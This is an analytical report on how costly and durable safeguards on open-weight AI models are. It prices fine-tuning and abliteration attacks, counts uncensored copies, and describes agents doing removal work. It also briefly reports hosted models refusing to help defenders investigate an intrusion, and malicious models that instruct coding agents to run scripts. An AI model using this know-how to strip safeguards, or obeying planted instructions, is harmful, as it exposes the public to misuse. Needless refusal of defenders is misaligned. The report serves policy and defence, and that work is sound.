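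The same problem affects comparisons between studies. O'Brien and colleagues used about three times as many steps as Zloczower and colleagues but more than twenty times as much text.

Chip-hours are a better unit because they have a market price. The attack O'Brien and colleagues ran took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. Multiplying the chip-hours by the hourly rental price per chip gives the computing cost. The prices below are illustrative, and the last column assumes 40 runs, the number of settings Hossain and colleagues tried for each attack.

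| Rental price per chip-hour | One run (34 chip-hours) | 40 runs (1,360 chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $68 | $2,720 |
| $4 | $136 | $5,440 |
| $10 | $340 | $13,600 |

Even an attack of ten thousand steps costs only about as much as a few tanks of petrol, and shorter attacks cost almost nothing. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the larger attack on TAR would take about 37 minutes and cost roughly $2.50 at $4 an hour.

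The filtered models withstood the 34 chip-hours of fine-tuning, so removing the safeguard with that data and those settings costs more than $136. C could still be lower, because somebody may find better settings, or supply the model with documents and avoid much of the training. Any figure for C needs a date, since prices change.

The price of one run leaves out several other costs. A fuller estimate is:

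C = n × h × p + L × w + D

The cost of removing a safeguard is nhp + Lw + D, where n is the number of runs, including failures, h is the chip-hours per run, p is the rental price per chip-hour, L is the hours of skilled work, w is the value of an hour of that work, and D is the cost of getting the data. Suppose an attack on a filtered model succeeds after 40 runs, each using 34 chip-hours at $4 per chip-hour. If the attacker also needs 80 hours of work at $60 an hour and $1,000 of data, the total is $11,240, about eighty times the price of a single run. An actor with $10,000 could not afford the whole attack but could easily afford one run with settings that somebody else had published.

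Failed attempts take time as well. Forty runs of 17 hours take 28 days if done one after another on the same two chips, or less than a day on 80 chips for the same rent. An attacker with patience but little money can do the 80 hours of work themselves, which would reduce the total to $6,440.

The data needed to remove a safeguard can be trivial or very hard to obtain, depending on the safeguard. Hossain and colleagues needed only 64 harmful examples to remove refusals from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which then scored 0.93 for harmfulness. O'Brien and colleagues used more than 24,000 specialised documents and still didn't restore what their filter had removed. They took the documents from a collection other researchers had assembled. An attacker without access to such a collection would have to know which papers to look for.

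The skill needed to remove a safeguard is the hardest part of the cost to estimate. The people who run these tests are machine-learning researchers, and they have answer keys that show when an attack has worked. Someone who wants help with biology because they don't know the subject may be unable to tell whether the model's answers are recovered knowledge or confident-sounding nonsense. Developers should therefore report both the price of the cheapest attack and the skill it required, as the threat profiles in the previous section do.

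All these figures are for fine-tuning, but methods that need no training can be cheaper still. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that such methods raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. C therefore has to be the price of the cheapest method, with or without training.

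## Deterring people with little skill

The cheapest attacks on present safeguards cost only a few dollars, so the price alone would stop almost nobody. Such a safeguard can still be useful if the people who want to remove it don't know how, or won't make the effort to find out. The most modest standard of durability therefore requires only that removal be too much trouble for someone with little skill acting alone.

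### What a low-skill actor lacks

"Low-skill" here means having little skill at changing a model. A low-skill actor lacks at least one of the following, some of which are easier to make up for than others.

| What the person lacks | How this hinders removal | What could make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning knowledge | Can't choose an attack or tell why it failed | A skilled helper, a ready-made tool or an AI agent |
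| Hardware | Can't run or retrain a large model at home | Rented chips or a smaller model |
| Suitable data | Has no examples to train on, or can't judge their quality | A published dataset or an agent that assembles one |
| Patience | Gives up after a failed attempt or two | An agent that works unattended |
| Firm intent | Loses interest when the model first refuses | Nothing that money can buy |

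Someone with little skill at removing safeguards can still be dangerous. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the people Anthropic blocked for using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development were scientists. A biologist who has never trained a model might be unable to remove a safeguard, but could make better use of the help it blocks than a machine-learning student who could remove it in an evening.

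### The argument for a modest barrier

The argument combines three claims: most people who would misuse a model are opportunists, small obstacles deter opportunists, and opportunists gain the most from a model because experts can manage without one. If all three are true, a safeguard that any machine-learning student could remove would still prevent much misuse.

The claim about opportunists is plausible for petty cybercrime. "Booters" are websites that sell denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which subscriptions start at a few dollars a month and customers need little technical skill. Some customers are teenagers disrupting school exams or knocking opponents out of online games, and many customers wrongly believe the attacks are legal.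 *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) describes "script kiddies", or low-skill opportunistic attackers, as the people with the most to gain from AI help with coding, though this is the study's premise rather than its result.

The claim is much weaker for weapons capable of mass killing, which few people have tried to build. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme, for example, was not opportunistic. Even if most would-be misusers are opportunists, they may account for little of the harm. Suppose 95 of every 100 are opportunists who would each do one unit of harm, and the other five are committed people who would each do 100 units. A barrier that stopped every opportunist would prevent 95% of the attempts but only 16% of the harm.

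### What small obstacles do to crime

Research on car theft offers good evidence that a small obstacle can prevent crime as well as move it elsewhere. An immobiliser is a cheap electronic device that stops a car from starting without the right key. European Union rules required one in all new cars from 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) uses data on thefts in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008 to estimate that the rule halved the risk of theft on average, even after allowing for thieves who switched to unprotected cars. Auto Express' *What is an immobiliser and does my car have one?* gives the estimate published in 2016 as about 40%.

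A more recent American case resembles tampering more closely, because the thieves followed published instructions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people posted videos showing how to steal Hyundai and Kia cars that had no immobiliser. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), from a research institute funded by American insurers, reports that theft claims for the two brands were more than eleven times as frequent in late 2023 as in early 2020. The manufacturers offered a software update, which worked only if the driver locked the car with the remote control. Even so, updated cars had 53% fewer theft claims than similar cars without the update, and 64% fewer thefts of the whole vehicle.

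But vandalism claims were 61% higher for the updated cars, presumably because thieves broke in before discovering that the car wouldn't start. Theft claims for the two brands as a whole also rose slightly during 2023. Some thieves may have moved on to cars without the update, which most eligible owners had not yet installed.

Obstacles to online crime have had briefer effects. In December 2022, police seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters (sites that sell denial-of-service attacks), about half of those then operating. Vu and colleagues found that more than half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day. Their new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visitors, so having to find a site again did put customers off. Attacks fell by 20–40% worldwide, but for about six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 made little difference.

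Vu and colleagues also describe an earlier campaign by Britain's National Crime Agency. From December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought search adverts warning people who looked for DDoS services that the attacks were illegal. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds and did nothing to make attacks harder. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the apparent effect vanished soon after the adverts ended.

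These findings carry over to AI safeguards only in part. A car thief has to defeat each car separately and usually risks arrest, while someone removing a safeguard can work undisturbed at home, and a single success can serve everyone who obtains the result. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that uncensored copies are already "readily accessible to individuals with little technical expertise". Police can also repeat a campaign when its effect wears off, but a developer can't strengthen a safeguard after release. Still, some booter customers didn't follow a site to its new address, which suggests that even a minor inconvenience matters to people with weak intent.

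### How much help there was to withhold

A safeguard can only withhold help that the model would otherwise have given, and on computer-based tasks that help is substantial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices attempted difficult biology problems, and some of the novices had up to 13 hours. Those with access to models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outperformed experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken without AI.

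Practical laboratory work has produced a very different result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

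For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which participants had used AI.

The study mainly measured how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the model group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were some signs that the models helped. 68.8% of the model group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But the models often supplied incorrect DNA sequences and materials,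 and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

These results suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices little help that a safeguard could have withheld. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that access to models made success at the three core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, the central estimate implies about 21 extra successes per 1,000 novices, and the top of the range about 89. These figures are only a rough guide to how many successes a perfect safeguard could have prevented, since the models may still have refused some requests without their filters. The participants also had a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

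The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Many participants may also have used the models poorly, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

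The trial also can't settle how much later models would help. In an essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organisers calls it a snapshot of mid-2025 and notes that it directly addressed only one threat, a novice working in a laboratory. It didn't test what models can do for trained scientists. A much larger effect in a future trial would matter, because forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold improvement with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

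A similar result in cybersecurity was out of date within a year. RAND had found that people using August 2025 models as chatbots gained no statistically significant advantage on hacking exercises, and almost never solved the harder ones in eight hours. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs for its user. With models available in April 2026 and prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, it solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The exercises had no active defenders, so real attacks may be harder. Laboratory work may change more slowly because it still depends on manual skill.

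The METR essay proposes repeating large trials about twice a year, but only where a company can reverse a release if the results are bad. An open-weight developer can't reverse a release, so it has to decide how durable a safeguard should be before anyone has measured how much the model helps novices, and without knowing what tools they will later use with it.

### When an AI agent does the engineering

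The main objection to relying on people's lack of skill is that AI agents can now do much of the engineering for them. Removing safeguards was becoming easier anyway. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) says that removal once took time and deep expertise but had become "dramatically more accessible" in recent months. An agent could also adjust an attack when it fails, which has so far required someone who understands machine learning.

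*PostTrainBench* (2026) measures whether agents can train models on their own. Each agent receives a base checkpoint and must turn it into a useful assistant, choosing the data and training method itself. In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, includes a closer result on one small model. OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the model's score from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version.

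These tasks were harmless, but they show that someone may no longer need to understand fine-tuning to use a published base checkpoint. Removing refusals from a finished model is probably easier, because that model already follows instructions. The agents in *PostTrainBench* did best on narrow tasks where success was easy to measure. Removing refusals is such a task, since anyone can see whether a model has answered. Adding missing knowledge is harder, because a novice can't easily check whether the answers are right.

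Righetti, Lukosiute and Black tested this harder case in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. They used Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences, whose developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. They wanted to know whether an agent could help someone without biological training undo this filtering. Lukosiute, who had worked as an AI engineer but had no background in biology, used Claude Code to fine-tune Evo 2 on the kind of data that its developers had excluded. The work took a weekend and cost about $760.

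The fine-tuned model became better at predicting the viral sequences it was trained on. On unseen sequences, its median perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 3.60 to 3.09, but this change was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore showed that an agent could do the engineering, but not that it had restored a dangerous ability. Righetti and colleagues judge that the modified model adds little risk, because other public models already perform better.

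They also acknowledge that the comparison with earlier work is imperfect. Black had spent several weeks on a similar experiment, but without the training code that other researchers later published. Lukosiute's engineering experience may also have helped. Even so, the agent found and processed the data, adapted the code and ran the training, which would have been the hardest parts for most people.

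If agents can do this reliably, the barrier becomes mainly money rather than skill. In the previous section's example of an $11,240 attack, 80 hours of skilled work accounted for $4,800. If an agent cut this to four hours and cost $200 to use, the total would fall to $6,880. The saving matters less than the fact that more people could make the attempt, since many people with $11,240 would not have known how to do the work or whom to hire. Someone still has to decide to remove the safeguard and pay for the attempt, so a modest barrier may continue to deter people who are merely curious.

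### Whether hosted agents would refuse

Many of the most capable AI agents run on their developers' computers, so the developers can refuse to help remove a safeguard and cut off customers who keep trying. If hosted agents reliably refused, people without machine-learning knowledge would have to use weaker agents or learn to remove safeguards themselves.

Some hosted models do refuse harmful tasks more often than open-source ones. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, giving them three attempts at each harmful task. The open-source models went ahead with every task at least once, while Anthropic's Claude models went ahead with substantially fewer. But most of the larger software systems built around models went ahead with about 95% of tasks or more, regardless of how well developers had trained the underlying model to refuse.

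Refusals are also less reliable when a request looks ordinary. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found that most commercial agents recognised some overt threats and personal attacks but rarely reacted to harm concealed by ordinary-looking actions. Fine-tuning requests can easily look ordinary too. During the Evo 2 experiment, Claude Code never refused or asked what the work was for. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' study of computer-based biology tasks, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

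Companies could make their agents more cautious, but this would also obstruct legitimate work. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, hosted models refused to help its staff investigate. The software developer Willison recounts that the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so the staff ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own systems. Someone trying to remove a safeguard could also switch to an open-weight model. Refusals by hosted agents therefore help deter people with little skill only until open-weight agents can do the same engineering, which may take only months.

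A developer relying on this standard should test the safeguard against people who have such agents. It could recruit people without machine-learning training, give each a small budget and a weekend, and compare how often they remove the safeguard with a hosted agent, an open-weight agent and no agent. Righetti and colleagues say a precise estimate of how much agents help would require a formal study with a control group. The developer would have to run that study before releasing the model and allow for the better agents that people will have later.

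## Copies with the safeguard already removed

Even if no novice can remove a safeguard, all of them may still be able to use the model without it, because one skilled person can remove it and post the result for everyone else to download. In the cost model min(C, A, R), R is the next user's cost of getting and running such an uncensored copy. R is prohibitively high until someone shares a copy, then falls to roughly the cost of downloading and running the model, however high C was.

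The fall can be steep even when C is modest. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. In *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about that analysis, Vonk (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200. Someone with $500 couldn't pay that, but if one person pays it and posts the result, a thousand people with $500 each can use the copy without paying for the removal.

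### The person the safeguard has to stop

A requirement therefore has to account for the most capable person willing to share a modified model, who may intend no harm. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, quotes the developer of a removal tool who regards safety training as "censorship" and says that removing it just turns a model into "an answering machine". Hobbyists who want franker fiction, or fewer refusals of harmless questions, generally remove all the refusals, so their copies may also help with cyberattacks.

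A safeguard also has to withstand attempts by many such people. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, identified at least 1,055 producers who published uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of removing a new safeguard, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 65%. With a one-in-200 chance each, it would be over 99%.

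The first uncensored copy also tends to appear sooner when more people try to make one. If N people work independently, and each has the same chance of succeeding every day, the expected wait for the first success is the average time one person would need, divided by N. A hundred people who would each need 100 days on average would produce the first copy in about a day. For the first copy to take a year, each of them would have to need 100 years on average. Real attempts aren't independent, because people share tools and advice, and any method takes some minimum time. Even so, the first uncensored copy can appear much sooner than a typical attacker would succeed.

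### How common uncensored copies are

Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 that were labelled as having had their safeguards removed. 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies of them, which store the weights less precisely so that they fit on cheaper hardware. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used records of which models were derived from others to identify 11,598 uncensored models. They tested 84 at random, and all were uncensored.

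The totals differ partly because they count different things. 10a Labs counted repositories, so the same weights can appear several times, and it didn't check its automated classification against human judgement. Lin and colleagues included models that never had a safeguard, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, whose more than 19 million downloads are weak evidence of demand for copies with safeguards removed. All three counts also cover mainly Hugging Face and exclude privately held copies. Even so, all three put the number of such models in the thousands.

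According to 10a Labs, producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The increase followed the release of a tool that removes a model's safeguards with a single command. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Once a model is public, it spreads mostly through copies made by other people. Only 24% of the producers also repackaged models, but each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies. Three accounts made 52% of those copies, some through semi-automated services that take requests. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals.

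Newer models have not been consistently harder to modify. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) applied the same safeguard-removal methods to five pairs of older and newer models. Afterwards, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 26 percentage points below the older model's to 37 points above it, depending on the pair and the method. Young also evaluated eight uncensored versions that other people had already published, two of them made from Qwen2.5-32B.

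### How soon the first copy appears

Reports on three releases in 2026 give rough upper limits for the time between publication of the weights and the first uncensored version.

| Model | Weights published | Uncensored version available by | Longest likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | End of August | 3 days |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | About 17 October | 23 October | 6 days |
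| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 23 October | 11 November | 19 days |

The date for GLM-5.3's weights comes from KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*, Wright (2026) describes the uncensored versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that a company called Abliteration sells as an online service, and dates the larger GLM-5.3 version to August. The DeepSeek release date is inferred from the number 1017 in the model's name. The Kimi dates are the publication dates of a news report on its release and of Stokel-Walker's article, which mentions an "unrestricted" version. Earlier copies may have gone unreported, so the true gaps between release and uncensored copy could be shorter.

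Z.ai's two-week delay to strengthen GLM-5.3's controls therefore bought at most three days before an uncensored version was on sale.

People who modify models also have a reason to hurry. *Racing to Release* (2026) found that modified models on Hugging Face tend to receive more recognition when they appear soon after the original, and when the original has many downloads. The study covered modified models in general, but if uncensored copies follow the same pattern, the most popular models will attract them soonest.

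### What keeps the price above zero

A downloaded copy is free, but the largest models need expensive hardware. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory, according to KIberblick, far more than an ordinary home computer has. Two Nvidia H200 chips have 282 GB between them. At an illustrative $4 per chip-hour, renting both would cost $8 an hour, or $800 for 100 hours. The user would also have to set up the software. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that, for open release in general, fewer people can use a model than the publication of its weights suggests, because users also need memory, chips and technical work.

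Running a smaller model avoids most of this expense. In the 10a Labs survey, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on laptops and home graphics cards. These models are much less capable than GLM-5.3, so hardware is a bigger obstacle to running the uncensored copies that would be most useful.

Hosted services remove that obstacle by running the model for the customer. Venice.ai, for example, charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models, according to 10a Labs. Lin and colleagues describe a web service that runs on an uncensored model and reportedly charges many of its users $19.99 a month. R may therefore be only a few dollars for light use, even for a customer without suitable hardware. Unlike a downloaded file, a hosted service has an operator whom the police can find and who could keep customer records. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos,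 is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects a "dark economy" of hidden services to develop, as has happened with malware.

An uncensored copy may also be worse than the original, or may comply without being much use. Young cites an experiment in which removing refusals raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Young also describes a defence that lets refusals be removed but trains the model to give false answers to most hazardous requests. Every copy would keep giving those answers until someone removed that training too, and a novice might not recognise them as false.

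Some copies are dangerous to the people who download them. Düzgün scanned about 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that all five carried the "uncensored" label. Two contained software that lets an attacker control a Windows computer remotely, and three instructed AI coding agents to download and run a script. Five malicious models among thousands of uncensored ones pose a small risk, though the scan may have missed others. The downloads suggest that fear of malware doesn't deter everyone.

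Takedowns raise R only a little. Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories by 29 November 2026, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available on Ollama, another popular source of models. Anyone who had already downloaded a file still had it. Takedowns of uncensored models have been less consistent. Stokel-Walker reports that in October Hugging Face removed a copy of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking but left similar ones online. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified had spread to five other platforms.

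Convenience still seems to matter. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise accelerated in mid-2025, as Ollama made models easier to install but before the surge in new uncensored models. The timing doesn't prove that Ollama caused the acceleration, but it fits the evidence from the booter seizures, where having to look for a new web address put off many customers. Because three accounts made more than half of the compressed copies, removing those accounts would probably inconvenience more users than pursuing the many people who remove safeguards.

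A low R doesn't by itself produce attacks. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This is only weak evidence that the copies are harmless, since an attack may leave no sign of which model the attacker used.

### Which durability figures still matter

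Once a good uncensored copy is easy to obtain, the cost of removing the safeguard (C) does not affect what a novice can do. If obtaining that copy costs $20 (R), raising C from $1,200 to $120,000 does not protect against someone who can spend $20.

The time and money a novice would need to remove a safeguard matter only until someone releases a copy of the model with it already removed. Some models are too obscure to attract such a copy, and a hospital's specialised model might go years without one. For a popular model, a developer should assume a copy will appear within days unless tests by highly skilled teams support a longer estimate.

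Developers should measure what removal would cost the strongest person or company likely to share access. A hobbyist might give up at $5,000, but a company can recover the cost from its customers. A thousand subscribers paying $20 a month would cover a $20,000 removal in one month, not counting the cost of running the model. A developer that assumes only hobbyists will try may therefore set the required C far too low. The test team should have a commercial service's budget and the skill to change weights directly, even if the people the developer fears most are novices.

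The developer also needs to know what the most capable copy without the safeguard could do on the hardware its users are likely to have. R can remain high after the first removal if removing the safeguard ruins the model, or if only a very large version keeps the dangerous ability. Testers should measure what compressed versions can do as well as the full model, since most people with modest hardware will run a compressed version.

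Durability figures remain more useful for missing knowledge than for refusals. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Moonshot reduced the hacking data used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. Removing the model's refusals wouldn't restore the missing knowledge. A hobbyist who only dislikes refusals has little reason to collect thousands of specialised documents and train the model on them. Far fewer people are therefore likely to make and share a copy that restores the dangerous ability than one that only removes refusals, although a single shared copy would be enough to make that ability available to others.

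## Buying time while defences are built

A safeguard that somebody will eventually remove can still be worth having if it lasts until the capability it withholds has become less dangerous. A flaw in a web browser, for instance, is useless to attackers once everyone has installed the fix. To buy enough time, a safeguard has to resist removal for longer than defenders need to prepare.

### When a risk window opens and closes

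A risk window is the period in which a capability is dangerous because defences against it are not yet in place. It opens when someone able and willing to cause harm can first obtain the capability, and closes when defences work well enough that the capability adds little danger. A safeguard shortens the window by delaying its opening.

Suppose a developer releases a model in January that could help criminals attack hospital computers, and hospitals need until December to protect themselves. Without a safeguard, the hospitals are exposed for eleven months. A safeguard that holds until July cuts this to five months, and one that holds until the following January prevents the exposure entirely. But both gains depend on the hospitals starting work in January. If they start only when the safeguard fails in July, they will still be exposed for eleven months.

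The time it takes to carry out one removal matters much less. The fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models took about 17 hours. If a better safeguard raised that to 170 hours, defenders would gain about six days. A TL-15 safe needs to last only 15 minutes because a guard may arrive, but nobody is likely to interrupt someone fine-tuning a model at home. A safeguard protects the public for the months or years in which nobody with the skill and desire to remove it can afford to.

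Because people share uncensored copies, the budget that matters is again that of the strongest person or company likely to share one.

### How fast removal gets cheaper

Computing gets cheaper every year, so a removal that only a company can afford today may be within a student's budget before long. If the removal cost falls by a factor of g each year, a safeguard that must stay above a budget B for T years needs a removal cost today of at least:

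C = B × gᵀ

The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold a year. It has also estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. If removal benefits only from cheaper hardware, g is 1.4. If it benefits equally from better algorithms, g is 1.4 × 3, or 4.2. For an actor with $10,000, the two rates give these requirements:

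| Protection wanted | Removal cost needed today (1.4-fold a year) | Removal cost needed today (4.2-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $11,800 | $20,500 |
| 1 year | $14,000 | $42,000 |
| 3 years | $27,400 | $741,000 |
| 5 years | $53,800 | $13.1 million |

Doubling the removal cost adds about two years of protection at the slower rate, but slightly less than six months at the faster one. The removal cost needed also depends on the budget of whoever might remove the safeguards. If a company with $50,000 might share an uncensored copy, three years of protection requires a removal cost of $137,000 at the slower rate and $3.7 million at the faster one.

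Researchers have not demonstrated anything close to this. The filtered models withstood the attack priced earlier, which used roughly $200 of computing. To last three years against an actor with $10,000, a safeguard would have to withstand about 140 times as much at the slower rate and 3,700 times as much at the faster. The gap may be smaller, since the $200 attack failed and removing the safeguard could cost more.

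These rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's threefold figure describes training a model to a given level of performance, and removal methods may improve at a different pace. They also seem to improve in jumps, as with the release of the one-command removal tool described earlier. A developer who had assumed smooth improvement would have overestimated how long refusals would last.

Removal also takes labour and data, which don't get cheaper just because chips do. In the earlier example of an $11,240 attack, computing accounted for $5,440, skilled work for $4,800 and data for $1,000. After three years at the faster rate, the computing would cost only $73, but the total would still be about $5,900, nearly all of it for labour and data. AI agents could reduce both of those costs. A forecast based on computing alone may therefore overstate how fast removal gets cheaper at first, then understate it once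 agents can do the work.

The price of using a model can fall faster still. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both could solve every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model of similar ability released five months later, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. In another pair, the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. These prices cover running a model, not removing its safeguards, but they affect what an attacker can do with the money left after a removal.

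Falling costs also reduce the most that any safeguard can make an attacker spend, which is the cost of training an equivalent model without one. Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, cost an estimated $10 million to train. For such a model, this limit would fall to $100,000 in nearly 14 years at the slower rate, or in a little over three years at the faster rate.

### Whether larger models are harder to tamper with

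The $200 figure comes from models with about 7 billion parameters, and the most capable open-weight models are much larger. If removal becomes harder as models grow, safeguards on large models might still buy useful time. A simple way to express this is a power law:

C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

C₀ is the removal cost of a model with N₀ parameters, N is the size of the larger model, and k describes how quickly the cost grows with size. A model ten times larger costs ten times as much to tamper with if k is 1, and a hundred times as much if k is 2.

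This table starts from $200 at 7 billion parameters and shows the k a safeguard would need to keep the removal cost above $10,000 for three years. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3's size as 320 billion parameters.

| Model size | k needed (1.4-fold a year) | k needed (4.2-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 320 billion (GLM-5.3) | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 700 billion | 1.1 | 1.8 |

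A natural starting assumption is that k is about 1, because a fine-tuning step on a model ten times larger takes roughly ten times as much computing. If the number of steps stays the same, the cost grows in proportion to size. Tampering with a filtered 320-billion-parameter model would then cost about $9,100 at release, already below $10,000. A 700-billion-parameter model would cost $20,000 at release and stay above $10,000 for about two years at the slower rate or six months at the faster one.

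Several things could make k lower than 1. Larger models usually learn more from each example, so an attacker may need fewer steps. Larger models might also reconstruct more of what a filter removed. Some very large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, so each step takes less compute than their total size implies.

But k could also be higher, depending on what the attacker needs. Without filtering, a larger model would have learned more about the dangerous subject, so an attacker who wants to match that unfiltered model has more knowledge to restore. An attacker who needs only a fixed level of help gains nothing from restoring the rest. The requirement should therefore name a fixed level of dangerous ability, as the example in the second section did, or k may look higher than it is.

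There is little evidence to settle the question. Hossain and colleagues' attacks worked about as well on a 70-billion-parameter model as on much smaller ones, so for refusals k is probably not much above 1. Nobody seems to have measured k for filtered models anywhere near that size. Filtering individual words and phrases instead of whole documents might leave a larger model with less material for reconstructing the missing knowledge, but a test would have to measure how hard that knowledge is to restore, not just how little of it the model has at release.

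Such a test would be expensive because it requires training several filtered models of different sizes and attacking each equally thoroughly. Without it, a developer has no good reason to assume that a safeguard tested on a small model will last longer on a large one.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Events in 2026 show how long a window of preparation can last. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from general release, as Chmura (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. It gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. It limited access because the model was skilled at writing exploits, programs that use a security flaw to attack a system. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say Anthropic was most concerned that the model could turn flaws into attack components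 and then combine these into a complete attack.

Open-weight models were well behind at first. CAISI tested several models on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, to measure how far a model gets towards a working exploit. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

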